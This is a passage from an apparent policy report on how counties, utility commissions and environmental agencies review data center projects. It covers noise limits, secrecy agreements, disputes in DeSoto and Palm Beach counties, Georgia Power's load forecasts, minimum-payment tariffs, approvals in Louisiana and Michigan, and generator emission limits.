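Only Festus and Frederick County have a noise limit in decibels. The Festus limit repeats the city code, but in Frederick County the developer accepted a limit of 55 decibels, 15 below what the site's industrial zoning would have allowed. To cut noise by 15 decibels only by switching off identical machines, an operator would have to stop about 97 of every 100.

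The federation concludes in its summary that none of the agreements contained binding job requirements. Its entries for El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis contradict this, since all three describe a financial penalty if the developer hires too few people. The St. Louis terms may not be final, and the Warrenton entry draws on a cost-benefit analysis of that city's agreement. The ten agreements are not a random sample, because they are the ones a research group managed to obtain. They show that a locality can include a penalty for missed job targets in an agreement, and that several accepted job estimates instead.

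Some of the agreements restrict what a locality can do if it learns more later. In DeKalb, ordinances the city passes after the project's approval apply to the developer only if the developer accepts them. Frederick County froze its zoning rules for the project during construction, and in return the developer will contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks and other local projects. A county that agrees to such a freeze before it understands a project's noise or water use may find the mistake expensive to correct.

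The federation also interviewed elected officials, economic development staff, water utility employees and community advocates in several states in 2026. Even officials with years of data center experience had learned about community benefits agreements, contracts like those in the table, only in the previous six months. Interviewees thought these contracts should supplement ordinances, because a contract can't fix a gap in the zoning code. Several knew of no data center that had ever closed, so nobody has tested the terms on cleaning up an abandoned site. The federation reports recurring themes without naming the speakers, so the interviews are better evidence that these difficulties exist than of how common they are.

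### Non-disclosure agreements and other secrecy

Site consultants often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements requiring them to keep a developer's information secret, sometimes including the developer's name. These agreements can worsen a small staff's lack of expertise. Nearly every local official the Federation of American Scientists interviewed had wondered who else had dealt with a data center, and they learned mostly through informal calls to counterparts elsewhere. An official who has signed a broad agreement may not be allowed to describe the project on such a call.

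Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company is buying, and competitors may learn where it plans to expand. Detailed floor plans and electrical drawings also raise security questions. Officials may fear losing the project to a county that will agree to secrecy. The argument about land prices mostly stops applying once the developer controls the site and has filed a public application. The security argument applies for longer, but much more to floor plans than to water use or noise at the property line.

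Secrecy can continue after the deal. DeKalb's agreement treats building plans as confidential. If someone files a public records request, the company gets time to review the documents and redact or withhold them, and it pays the city's costs if a lawsuit follows. El Paso may inspect its site once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. The most consistent complaint about this stage that the federation heard from water utility employees and environmental advocates was that, without standard reporting from each facility, they could not compare actual use with what the developer had promised when it sought its permits.

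A Florida law passed in 2026 lets developers ask for their initial plans to be kept out of public records for up to 12 months, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). That can be longer than the roughly seven months DeSoto County took to go from its first rezoning for a data center to its votes on a much larger expansion.

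### Tax revenue and the duty to decide

Officials often have to act before they have good answers. If a by-right application meets the written standards, staff have to approve it. When a Florida board decides whether to rezone a single site, it acts in a quasi-judicial role, so its members, somewhat like judges, must hear the evidence and apply legal criteria without committing themselves in advance. A county without its own expert is less informed and also in a weaker legal position, because if the applicant's study is the only technical evidence at the hearing, a board that refuses will have little evidence to support its decision on appeal.

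The shortage of time can also hurt developers. In Upper Merion Township, Pennsylvania, the developer O'Neill proposed five hyperscale data centers near King of Prussia. Planning commissioners declined to recommend three of them. Before they could consider the other two, he sued for an extension, arguing that he had too little time to address officials' concerns. A county judge lifted the injunction that had stopped the process, and township supervisors then denied the campus, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*.

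Tax revenue gives officials a substantive reason to approve data centers. The federation reports that property taxes from the Cedar Rapids project could reach $1 billion. The city will rebate an estimated $529 million over 20 years, and the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund. Even after the rebate, the city could keep several hundred million dollars. City staff can't know whether they made a good deal, because that depends on what the buildings and equipment will be worth in 10 or 20 years. The federation recommends that localities grant incentives only if they can reopen the terms after five years. One official it interviewed called incentives necessary but warned that a locality that gives away too much loses its main reason for wanting a data center.

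Warrenton, Missouri, had 8,429 residents at the 2020 census and will issue $85 billion in bonds for its project, which the federation calculates is about $10 million per resident. The city will take title to the data center's equipment and lease it back, which exempts the equipment from property tax while the bonds are outstanding. The developer will instead pay most local taxing bodies a quarter of the normal tax. Because bonds of this type are mainly a device for creating the tax exemption, the per-resident figure overstates the danger to residents. It is a better indication of how complicated a deal the small city government had to judge.

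### DeSoto County

The public knows how DeSoto County, Florida, handled its data center application largely because the local news organization Suncoast Searchlight obtained staff emails through a public records request. Emails and votes are strong evidence of what happened in one county, but they are of little use for estimating how often it happens elsewhere, because reporters tend to request records where residents are already angry and rarely cover quiet approvals.

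DeSoto County's poverty rate is just under 22 percent, and its orange crop has fallen by 90 percent in a decade, largely because of a plant disease. DCIP Group, a Texas developer, proposed gas-powered data centers on the site of a retired power plant. Its chief executive, Jon Brown, said revenue from the first phase could equal half the county's current budget, according to Business Observer's *Texas developer proposes multibillion-dollar data center to be built in rural DeSoto*. In March 2026 the commissioners rezoned 34 acres. DCIP then applied to rezone over 800 more and hoped eventually to build more than a dozen data centers on 1,300 acres.

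DeSoto County reviewed the data center project under a pilot program to speed up economic development. Staff called the schedule "aggressive," according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause* (2026). On May 14, planning director Misty Servia wrote to a consultant on the application that "we don't have time to go through the normal review and comment process." She said the board had directed staff to move quickly.

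The county's growth plan forbids rezoning farmland for power plants, and DCIP wanted gas turbines that could generate up to 4 gigawatts. County planners wrote in their staff report that the project "cannot be found to be compliant" with the plan, though they added that further evidence might let the board decide otherwise. At a March meeting, DCIP's consultant Kerri Burns argued that the plan's definition of a power plant, which describes a "public service use," did not cover turbines whose power would never leave the site. The commissioners accepted this and also agreed that the turbines would be an "ancillary" use of the land.

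The turbines would take up the same land and release the same exhaust whoever used the electricity, though Burns's argument has some basis in the text. Michael Cork, a Harvard public health researcher, told Suncoast Searchlight that a data center with its own gas turbine is "functionally a power plant." If the commissioners had agreed with their planners, the developer would probably have needed an amendment to the growth plan. In Florida, that requires a planning commission hearing and two county commission hearings, with state agencies reviewing the draft after the first county commission hearing, according to Alachua County's account of how it would handle data centers. DeSoto's commissioners avoided those steps by accepting the developer's reading.

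County planners also met DCIP online. According to AI-generated notes of the meeting, they discussed giving the board "clear and strong ammunition" for its decision, and a participant suggested a virtual neighborhood meeting to manage opposition. The software may have recorded some words incorrectly, so the exact wording deserves little weight, but the notes are better evidence that planners and the developer discussed how to present the application to the board.

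Much of the basic information was missing. Brown told Suncoast Searchlight that the project could use from zero to 3 million gallons of water a day, because the company did not yet know what it would build. DCIP promised closed-loop cooling and low noise but gave few specifics, and the project's emissions and full environmental effects were also unclear. Cork had estimated that fine particles from a gas-powered data center in Virginia could cause more than $50 million in medical costs. Brown objected that an environmental group had paid for the study, that it had not been peer reviewed, and that the Virginia project was not comparable. These objections are fair, though the first applies equally to studies paid for by developers. Cork had used a federal health model and the Virginia project's air permits, so the county could have commissioned a similar estimate once DCIP supplied emissions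 figures.

On June 23, before anyone had filled these gaps, the commissioners responded to nearly three hours of public comment by asking their attorney to draft a one-year moratorium. They would not discuss DCIP's application, citing due process and the upcoming quasi-judicial hearing, as Herman reported in *After public outcry, DeSoto County moves forward on data center moratorium* (2026). The planning commission recommended that the moratorium cover DCIP's pending applications. On July 28 the commissioners followed their attorney's advice and excluded those applications, so DCIP's project, the largest in the county, could proceed while the county considered its first data center rules.

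The project did not win the expansion. *DeSoto County rejects data center rezoning, with another vote ahead* (Herman, 2026) reports that the county rejected a data center rezoning at a hearing on October 27, and WGCU's *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (2026) reports that it blocked the proposal again the next night. A board can approve or refuse a project without knowing how much water it will use. Refusing was arguably safer, because a developer can often return with firmer figures, while an approval can create rights that a county finds hard to take back.

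### Palm Beach County

PBA Holdings owns a 202-acre site in Palm Beach County, Florida, west of a neighborhood called Arden. The county had already approved a business park there with about 200,000 square feet of data center space, and in January 2024 it added 64 acres to the site without controversy. Opposition grew in December 2025, when it became clear that the owner wanted a hyperscale AI data center, known as Project Tango.

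Project Tango's owner needed Palm Beach County's approval to expand. It asked to postpone the April 2026 zoning hearing (WUWF, 2026). On July 1, county staff said the proposal met the zoning rules if the developer followed a long list of conditions (WJNO, *Palm Beach County Staff Recommends AI Data Center Approval*, 2026). The zoning commission voted against it the next day (Brutus, *Palm Beach County zoning commission votes against AI data center 'Project Tango'*, 2026). On July 15, after a 12-hour hearing, the county commissioners voted five to one to deny the application, which would have allowed a 1-million-square-foot data center and 2.3 million square feet of warehouses (The Real Deal, *Palm Beach County nixes proposed Project Tango data center*, 2026). The earlier approval for more than 2 million square feet of data center and warehouse space remained in force (Hoffman, *Palm Beach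 County commissioners reject Project Tango*, 2026).

PBA also applied to change the mix of uses in the county-approved plan, a request staff could decide without a commissioners' vote. Staff asked for studies of noise, vibration and heat, and for an 850-foot setback for the buildings. They also asked what the data center's capacity would be in megawatts and how the owner would eventually close it.

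On September 28 PBA's lawyer, Ethan Loeb, objected that staff were imposing requirements not in the zoning code. He warned of "potentially catastrophic financial liability" for the county, according to *Project Tango lawyer threatened county* (Engelhardt, 2026), and said the zoning director, Wendy Hernandez, was creating "significant personal liability" for herself. On October 7 Hernandez approved the application with many conditions, some of which PBA would not accept. The approval raised the data center space from 200,000 to nearly 700,000 square feet, close to 70 percent of the size the commissioners had refused in July, according to *Project Tango grows* (Engelhardt, 2026).

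The threat may have worked, but the dates alone can't prove it. Staff had found in July that an even larger data center could meet the zoning rules, so they might have approved this one anyway. Hernandez also kept conditions that the owner rejected. Besides making threats, Loeb's letter made the ordinary legal point that an official who approves changes under a code can generally demand only what the code requires. If the code does not mention heat or vibration studies, the official has a weak basis for insisting on them, even if they would be useful.

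The requests were sensible. Estimates of both water use and the number of cooling units start from the number of megawatts. Under the noise formula, increasing the distance to the property line from 300 to 850 feet lowers the noise by about 9 decibels, three times the reduction from switching off half the units. Palm Beach's staff evidently knew what to ask for, and the dispute was over whether they had the authority to ask.

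By late October the county was reconsidering its data center rules (Brutus 2026, *Palm Beach County rethinks data center rules*). In November Engelhardt reported that the county would soon repeat the public hearing on Project Tango. If the commissioners amend the zoning code to require noise, vibration and heat studies, staff will have the authority that Loeb argued they lacked. PBA will probably respond that the new rules can't apply to the space Hernandez has already approved.

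## Utility commission dockets: load forecasts, special contracts and who bears the risk

When Palm Beach County's staff asked how many megawatts a data center would draw, the owner's lawyer objected that the question went beyond the zoning code. A utility commission can legally require an answer, at least from a utility. The answer also matters more there, because if the figure is too high, the utility may build a power plant that nobody needs, and its other customers may pay for it for decades.

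### How a case runs

A case usually begins when a utility asks to build something or to charge a new price. Its application includes a load forecast, cost estimates and written testimony from its witnesses. Commission staff and intervenors, the outside parties the commission admits to the case, test these with written questions, their own testimony and cross-examination at a hearing. Often some of the parties settle before the commissioners vote.

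Nearly all of the evidence in a docket comes from the utility. The commission lacks the internal records behind a filing, as the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative points out, and the records a utility does hand over may be too voluminous to check. FirstEnergy, a multistate utility company, mislabeled lobbying expenses tied to political corruption so that customers paid for them. Federal auditors, guided by the results of a criminal investigation, found the mislabeling, which rate cases had missed.

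Load forecasts are harder to audit than accounts because there are no records of future demand to check them against. Utilities earn a regulated profit on the money they invest, so a high forecast supports more construction and more profit. They also have legitimate reasons to forecast high, since a utility that plans for too little demand may turn away a new employer or run short of power. Commission staff have to work out how much of a single figure comes from each motive.

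The data center company knows most about its future demand, but it is usually a customer and not a party to the case. If the utility never asked how the company calculated its load, the commission can't get the calculation by sending the utility more questions. *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (Eberle and Kadoch 2026), a paper for an organization that advises regulators, says commissions may need new legislation to compel information from data center companies. Nondisclosure agreements cover much of the information the utility does have.

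### How a utility forecasts large loads

Georgia offers the best public view of a large-load forecast because the commission's staff analyzed one in detail in their testimony. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Trokey, Drugan and Pol, 2025) comes from the head of the commission's electric section and two outside consultants.

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, forecasts ordinary growth from past trends and other data. It then adds commercial projects above 115 megawatts and industrial projects above 45 through what it calls a load realization model. The model starts with the peak demand that each developer has announced and multiplies it by the chances that the project will go ahead. Leaving out delays, the calculation for one project is roughly

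expected load = announced load × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × m

where P₁ is the probability that the developer chooses Georgia, P₂ the probability that it chooses Georgia Power as its supplier, P₃ the probability that the project reaches operation, and m the share of its announced load that it will really use.

Suppose a developer announces a 1,000-megawatt project and holds an option to buy a site. Georgia Power treated an option as equal to ownership and set P₁ at 100 percent, while staff proposed 50 percent. If P₂ is 60 percent, P₃ is 90 percent and m is 80 percent (values invented for this example), the project adds 432 megawatts to the forecast under the utility's rule and 216 under the staff's. For a developer with no site, Georgia Power set P₁ at 50 percent and staff proposed 25 percent.

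Staff also compared four successive forecasts for 2025 with the large load that had arrived by July 31 of that year.

| Forecast | Excess over actual load | Forecast share of announced load minus actual share | Actual share of announced load |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 454% | 29 points | about 6% |
| Budget 2025 | 126% | 14 points | about 11% |
| February 2025 | 84% | 13 points | about 15% |
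| Budget 2026 | 16% | 3 points | about 19% |

The public copy of the testimony redacts the last column, but dividing the third column by the second gives approximate values. The October 2023 forecast was about five and a half times the load that arrived. Georgia Power finished the newest forecast in August 2025, after the date of the comparison, and it was still 16 percent too high.

This test covers only 11 projects, three of which had no load at all, and more load could have arrived between July and December. But the power plants at issue were for 2029 to 2031, four to six years ahead, and the errors were larger for years further ahead. Georgia Power's forecast for summer 2027 also fell with each new version, from 20,633 megawatts to 19,796, while its latest forecast for 2031 and beyond rose.

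Data centers caused most of the forecast error. Operating factories and clean-energy plants drew about as much power as the utility expected, while data centers drew far less. Of the 135 data center projects that had entered Georgia Power's pipeline, 33 had left it by mid-2025. Those 33 projects totaled 11,332 megawatts, and 16 of them were canceled outright.

Some of the mistakes were clerical. For seven data centers, the model's schedule for adding load did not match the signed contract. The model also counted an eighth as fully contracted when only half its load was, and left out a one-third cut in the load of a ninth. Staff found these errors by asking the company for its data, which shows that a few specialists with access can catch such mistakes. They still could not repeat the whole calculation because they lacked the software that Georgia Power used to turn the model's output into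 peak demand, so they estimated a conversion factor from its published results.

Later figures are better for the utility. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) lists 12,400 megawatts of commitments from large customers as of March 31, 2026, up from 3,600 in October 2023. About 9,600 megawatts of that came from signed contracts and the rest from requests for service. Of the 31 projects behind the total, 21 had broken ground and 10 were online. The commitments resolve the doubt about whether customers would sign, but because the report counts announced load, it doesn't test the staff's other finding, that data centers use much less power than they announce.

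### One project in several forecasts

A developer may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can connect soonest. If four utilities each assume a 50 percent chance of getting the same 1,000-megawatt project, their forecasts together include 2,000 megawatts for a campus that will never use more than 1,000. Each forecast may look cautious to the commission reviewing it, since it counts only half of a genuine request. Finding the error requires adding up the probabilities across utilities, which is hard because utilities usually keep developers' names confidential.

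At a February 2026 roundtable for regulators from about a dozen states, participants complained that developers "played off" states against each other to get better terms (NARUC, 2026). One commissioner proposed a "black box," a confidential clearinghouse where someone could see the projects covered by nondisclosure agreements and remove duplicate requests. Nobody at the meeting knew of anyone building one. New York had 11.9 gigawatts of large-load requests that month, and its Public Service Commission opened a case on how to handle them. The commission's first question to the public, in its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), was how to forecast and verify large loads accurately.

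Charging for a place in the queue removes some duplicate requests. Regulators at the roundtable reported that AEP Ohio's queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the utility began applying a large-load tariff with heavy financial obligations. Some of the 17 gigawatts that left may have been serious projects that went to a cheaper state, so the drop is not an exact measure of speculation. Participants also doubted that any price would screen out the largest companies. One argument was that such a company could absorb a $2 billion loss without much trouble. If so, a large deposit is weak evidence that it will build.

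### Special contracts and the Harvard review

In a special contract, one customer negotiates its own price and terms with the utility, usually subject to the commission's approval. A Harvard review of nearly 50 proceedings on data center rates, including 40 on special contracts, found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Commission decisions in ordinary rate cases are long and engage with the evidence.

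The researchers attribute this largely to how few people take part. Commissions often agree to keep the contract secret, so outsiders can't estimate its cost. Taking part is expensive, and other customers lose money only if the contract shifts costs to them in a later rate case. Staff and consumer advocates sometimes raised concerns about cost shifting but lacked the time to develop them. As a result, commissioners have only the utility's analysis to rely on.

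The analysis is also unusually hard to judge. A rate case divides costs among large groups, such as households or factories, but in a special-contract case the utility says it can isolate the cost of serving one customer. Suppose power from a utility's existing plants costs $50 per megawatt-hour on average and power from a new plant costs $80. A contract at $60 covers the cost of serving the customer by the first measure and loses $20 per megawatt-hour by the second. The utility can use one measure to justify the contract and the other in its next rate case.

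Some legislatures have weakened review further. Kansas lets its commission approve special rates, even below cost, to gain jobs and tax revenue. A Mississippi law removed the state commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

The review is good evidence that scrutiny was thin. It does not measure how much money moved from households to technology companies, and the researchers accept that a data center could in theory overpay. Their clearest example of a utility shifting costs did not involve a data center. Duke Energy offered one large customer a $325 million discount and planned to raise other customers' rates to cover it. This became public only because a competitor sued Duke under antitrust law and obtained internal documents.

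Utilities answer that newer contract terms solve the problem. Georgia Power (2025) described its commission's rules for large customers as "safeguarding residential and small business customers from additional costs." E&E News reported that data center companies say they are willing to pay for all the grid upgrades they need. AEP Ohio originally proposed that data centers pay for at least 90 percent of their maximum demand for ten years, whether or not they used the power.

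Neighboring utilities objected that even this would leave their own customers exposed to costs. PJM, the organization that runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, divides half the cost of new regional lines among utilities by their share of the region's demand. AEP will pay a larger share if its data centers are built, but if they aren't, its share will stay about the same and customers in other states will help pay for lines planned for those data centers. Ohio's commission can't fix this in a contract, because federal regulators approve the formula.

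State formulas can also shift costs to households. In Virginia, commission staff reviewed a $23 million power line for one data center and found that the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed" without the data center. Households would still pay about half the cost under the utility's existing rates.

### What a minimum payment covers

A large-load tariff usually aims to reduce the risk through a long contract, a minimum payment, collateral and an early-exit fee.

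If a utility builds a $3 billion plant that lasts 30 years and recovers the cost evenly, it must collect $100 million a year, ignoring the return it earns on the unpaid balance. A data center that contracts for the plant's whole output for 15 years pays $1.5 billion. The other $1.5 billion is still unrecovered when the contract ends, even if the data center has met all its obligations.

The terms that Ohio's commission approved require data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their projected use, plus an exit fee if they withdraw, according to a letter from four U.S. senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

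| What the data center does | Pays ($ million) | Left unrecovered ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all its contracted power for 15 years | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Uses 40 percent, with no minimum payment | 600 | 2,400 |
| Uses 40 percent, with an 85 percent minimum | 1,275 | 1,725 |
| Leaves after 5 years of full use, with no exit fee | 500 | 2,500 |
| Leaves after 5 years and pays the remaining 10 years' minimums | 1,350 | 1,650 |
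| Uses all its power and pays the plant off in 15 years | 3,000 | 0 |

A minimum payment protects other customers well against a data center that uses too little power or quits early. In the example, it cuts the extra loss from low use from $900 million to $225 million. It does not cover the plant's costs in the second half of its life. Only a longer contract or faster payments can do that, and faster payments would double the data center's annual charge for the plant.

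Whether the unrecovered amount becomes a loss depends on future demand. If demand keeps growing, other customers may need the half-paid plant in year 16, but otherwise they pay for capacity they don't need. Regulators at the NARUC roundtable were unsure whether even strong tariffs would remain effective over 10 to 15 years, since no large-load contract has yet run its full term in any state.

### Georgia

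In January 2022 Georgia Power filed a long-range plan with no significant data center growth. By February 2025 it expected peak demand to rise 9,354 megawatts by the winter of 2031–32, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*. In February 2026 the commission's executive director told state legislators that projected new load had gone from about 400 megawatts to nearly 10,000, according to an AI-generated account of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Public Service Commission seeks staff for construction monitoring as data‑center load grows* (2026). The order supports the larger figure.

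Georgia Power applied on July 30, 2025 for permission to add almost 9,900 megawatts of gas plants, batteries, solar power and purchased power. On November 12 the commission's staff recommended approving only what signed contracts supported. Its main recommendation was to approve 3,125 megawatts, according to The Augusta Press' *Tentative agreement with Georgia Power could mean new capacity for data centers*. Nearly 70 percent of the request was for customers who had not signed contracts. Most existing contracts dated from 2023 and 2024, before the commission's new rules, and let customers leave without penalty. Planning only for signed contracts would lower the forecast by about 4,500 megawatts by 2031 and save roughly $17.5 billion in capacity costs.

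Staff also warned that the commission would have little power to correct a mistake later. As their attorneys read Georgia law, the commission could refuse to charge customers for cost overruns or bad management of an approved plant, but not on the grounds that the plant had turned out to be unnecessary.

Georgia Power replied that the staff's plan would "stifle economic development growth in Georgia" and that customers had signed for nearly 2,000 megawatts in the previous six months (Now Habersham, *Georgia Power's data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*).

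On December 10, four weeks after their testimony, staff signed a settlement that approved the whole request with conditions. In setting rates for 2029 to 2031, Georgia Power must assume a fixed minimum of revenue from large customers, enough to make a typical household's bill at least $8.50 a month lower than it would otherwise be. If the data centers don't come, the company absorbs the shortfall. Bills could still rise for other reasons. The commissioners adopted the settlement unanimously on December 19, less than five months after the application and almost three months before the legal deadline.

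Outsiders saw much less than the staff did. Georgia Power had been treating its forecasting methods as trade secrets, according to GPB News' *PSC staff tells commission Georgia Power’s request for new capacity could cost customers money*. The data centers' share of projected growth and their actual megawatt use are redacted in the public testimony. Two days before the vote, two nonprofits asked to see the secret material under a confidentiality agreement. The chairman granted them a hearing on whether they could have access, and the commission approved the power plants at the same session.

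The environmental groups had asked for a delay until January, when two new commissioners would take office, but the chairman refused. In February the new members, both Democrats, voted to reopen the case and lost three to two, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia PSC declines to rethink Georgia Power expansion for data centers*. The commission might therefore have approved the plants even after a delay, though perhaps on stricter terms.

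The settlement moved some of the risk to the company, but only through 2031. The gas plants are due to open in November 2029 and November 2030, so this protection covers little more than two years of their operation. The commission says it can still change or reverse its approval if too few data centers sign (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). By then the company will have spent money on the plants, and staff had testified that the commission would have limited ability to refuse those costs.

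Georgia Power has since accepted stronger terms. On July 27, 2026 it filed its seventh contract under the new rules, and the staff cleared it in 30 days. In a joint statement filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission on August 26, the company agreed not to charge households and smaller businesses for losses if a data center ends such a contract early. It also agreed to raise the $8.50 to $15 if the commission approves enough contracts to cover the new plants. The promise about early termination applies only during each contract's original term, so it does not cover the second half of the plant's life in the worked example.

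The commission's order requires staff to monitor construction at 15 projects that Georgia Power will own. In February 2026 the executive director asked legislators to fund one engineer and one financial analyst for this work and for the extra load cases, and said he might ask for more later. The monitors track schedules and spending during construction so that the commission can reject wasteful costs. Monitoring can do little about the staff's main worry in November, which was that the plants might not be needed.

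### Louisiana

In one case, the utility Entergy Louisiana wanted to build three gas plants with a total capacity of 2,262 megawatts for a single customer, a Meta data center in Richland Parish. A Meta subsidiary called Laidley would sign the power contract.

In March 2025, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the commission to make Meta and Laidley parties to the case, and to dismiss the application if the companies refused to take part (*Joint Motion to Declare Parties as Necessary*, 2025). They argued that they could not get the evidence any other way. After the judge ruled against them, they appealed to the commissioners. Entergy and the commission's staff opposed the appeal, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. The public copy of the *Direct Testimony of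 Catherine Kunkel*, filed that April for the two nonprofits, redacts the number of megawatts the data center would use.

Commission staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association joined Entergy in a settlement, parts of which they filed under seal (Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025)). Consumer and industrial groups objected. The commissioners approved the settlement four to one on August 20, 2025, two months earlier than planned, according to RTO Insider's *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule*. The NARUC roundtable discussed Louisiana's ability to review a major project in under nine months as a benefit of making the customer finance everything, on the argument that a commission can move faster when other customers aren't paying.

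The utility also helped write the decision. Two days before the vote, Entergy vice president Larry Hand emailed Commissioner Foster Campbell a motion approving the project, according to WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026). The commission's lawyer read it into the record as Campbell's motion, almost word for word, including a passage about Campbell's own life. Commissioner Davante Lewis said he often shares draft language with parties to check dates and procedure, but objected to a utility writing a commissioner's reasons and praise. The emails show that a commissioner with his own staff and lawyer relied on the applicant for the text, though they don't prove that the vote would otherwise have gone differently.

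When the commissioners approved the power contract, Laidley, the only customer to sign it, belonged to Meta, one of the world's richest companies. Laidley has since passed to a new owner called Beignet, which rents the data center to Meta. The nonprofits asked the commission to investigate the change (Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*). Whether it weakens the contract's protection depends on who guarantees Laidley's payments.

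In March 2026 Entergy applied for a much larger second round. The plan would cost $21.37 billion, and another Meta subsidiary, Evest, would back it with a 20-year contract (WRKF, 2026). The campus had grown from about 2,600 megawatts to as much as 7,500. In April the commissioners fast-tracked the case and let Entergy skip the judge's recommendation (Alliance for Affordable Energy, *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech*, 2026).

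The nonprofits then subpoenaed Meta, and on July 10 Judge Melanie Verzwyvelt ordered the company to produce its load calculations and the documents behind its job and investment figures. Meta replied that these were trade secrets and that the groups could question Entergy instead, according to WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026). But Entergy relies on Meta's figures without independently checking them, so questioning it could not show how Meta calculated them. Susan Miller, the nonprofits' lawyer, said that perhaps only two of the ten gas plants in the combined plans were justified, but that nobody could tell without the calculations.

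Meta's concern about competitors was reasonable, since load figures could reveal how much computing it plans to install. A commission can address that concern by limiting who reads the documents, and the parties were already arguing over a rule that would let only lawyers and outside experts see the most sensitive material. Louisiana's commission had the power to demand the data. On August 12, however, the commissioners voted three to one to overrule the judge and let Meta withhold it, according to *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* (2026), an account by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, one of the losing parties.

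The Alliance expected a vote on the plants themselves in December 2026. If Evest pays for the $21.37 billion of equipment evenly over a 30-year life, about $7 billion will remain unpaid when its 20-year contract ends. Louisiana's commission says it makes such customers finance all of their infrastructure. That protects other customers only if the payments recover the full cost before the contract ends, or if someone else wants the power afterward.

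### Michigan

Michigan's largest case concerned the Oracle and OpenAI campus in Saline Township. At the end of October 2025, the utility, DTE Electric, asked the state commission to approve special contracts for about 1.4 gigawatts. It asked for approval without a contested case, which lets outside parties demand documents and cross-examine witnesses. The public copies of the contracts were heavily redacted. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents Michigan's utility customers, wanted a contested case. The commission approved the contracts on December 18, with conditions meant to keep the data center's costs off other customers' bills.

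Commissioners and staff could still examine the contracts privately, and a strict minimum payment protects customers whether or not the public has read it. But Georgia's staff had three and a half months and a formal right to question the company before they reported that the company's model was inconsistent with its signed contracts. Nobody outside Michigan's commission had a comparable chance to look for errors. According to the senators' letter, Michigan utilities must now report each year how many large customers they have, how much power those customers use and whether their contracts have changed. Those reports could show that the Saline Township campus is using less power than DTE planned for, but only after the commission has approved the contracts.

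## Environmental permits and reviews: modeled emissions, water and missing facts

Whether a campus's gas turbines and backup generators need a major-source air permit depends on how much pollution they could release in a year. The environmental agency calculates this amount from the applicant's own figures, and the result often depends on how many hours a year the applicant promises to run the machines.

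### How an hours limit decides the permit

An agency estimates a site's potential to emit one pollutant with a short calculation:

potential to emit = power × emission rate × hours allowed per year

A campus with 200 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each would have 600,000 kilowatts of generating capacity. Emergency generators of this size generally have to meet the federal Tier 2 standard, which allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of that is nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the lungs. At full power the generators would release up to 3.84 million grams, or about 4.2 tons, an hour. At that rate they would reach the 250-ton threshold for a major-source permit in 59 hours. The stricter Tier 4 standard, for generators that run routinely, allows about a tenth as much and usually requires a catalyst on the exhaust.

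| Hours at full power in a year | Tier 2 generators (tons) | Tier 4 generators (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 102 | 11 |
| 59 | 250 | 26 |
| 100 | 423 | 44 |
| 500 | 2,116 | 222 |
| 8,760 (all year) | 37,080 | 3,882 |

In a 1995 memorandum, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested that states assume an emergency generator runs 500 hours a year unless a stricter limit applies. On that assumption, the Tier 2 campus's potential emissions would be about eight times the major-source threshold. If the developer accepts a limit of 50 hours, potential emissions fall to 212 tons and the campus avoids major-source review. A limit of 23 hours would also keep them below 100 tons, the threshold for a federal operating permit.

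Most backup generators run only a few hours a year, so a low limit is usually realistic. But an hour of testing each month plus one two-day blackout would total 60 hours. Real emissions would probably be lower than those in the table, because operators often test at partial load and install spare machines. But in a long blackout, an operator has a strong reason to keep the generators running and deal with the violation afterward.

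The agency learns the generators' running hours mostly from the operator's own meter readings. An inspector with the fuel delivery records and time to read them can easily check those readings. A large diesel generator produces roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, so running the campus's generators at full power for 59 hours would burn about 2.5 million gallons.

### The air model

The developer of a major source must also show, by computer modeling, that the surrounding air will still meet national standards. The basic equation gives the concentration of a pollutant at ground level, directly downwind of a smokestack:

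C = Q / (π u σ_y σ_z) × exp(−H² / 2σ_z²)

Q is the emission rate, u the wind speed, and H the height at which the plume levels off. The two σ terms are the plume's sideways and vertical spread. Regulatory software also accounts for terrain, nearby buildings and several years of hourly weather. The agency then adds the pollution already in the air and compares the total with the standard.

The predicted concentration is proportional to the emission rate Q, so an applicant who understates emissions by half also understates the effect on neighbors by half. Plume height H can matter more. Where the plume has spread 50 meters vertically, raising H from 50 to 100 meters cuts the predicted concentration by 78 percent. Plume height depends partly on how hot and fast the exhaust is, and a turbine at partial load usually has a weaker plume than one at full power. A reviewer therefore needs to check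 both which loads the consultant modeled and whether the final number is below the limit.

### xAI in Memphis

The best-documented dispute over data center turbines concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over a second site, says that xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had 16 gas turbines and no air permit by August 2024. By the end of March 2025 it had 35 turbines, able to generate 421 megawatts. The complaint adds that neighbors and community groups, including the NAACP, went to public meetings, wrote hundreds of letters and comments, and repeatedly called for the unpermitted turbines to stop.

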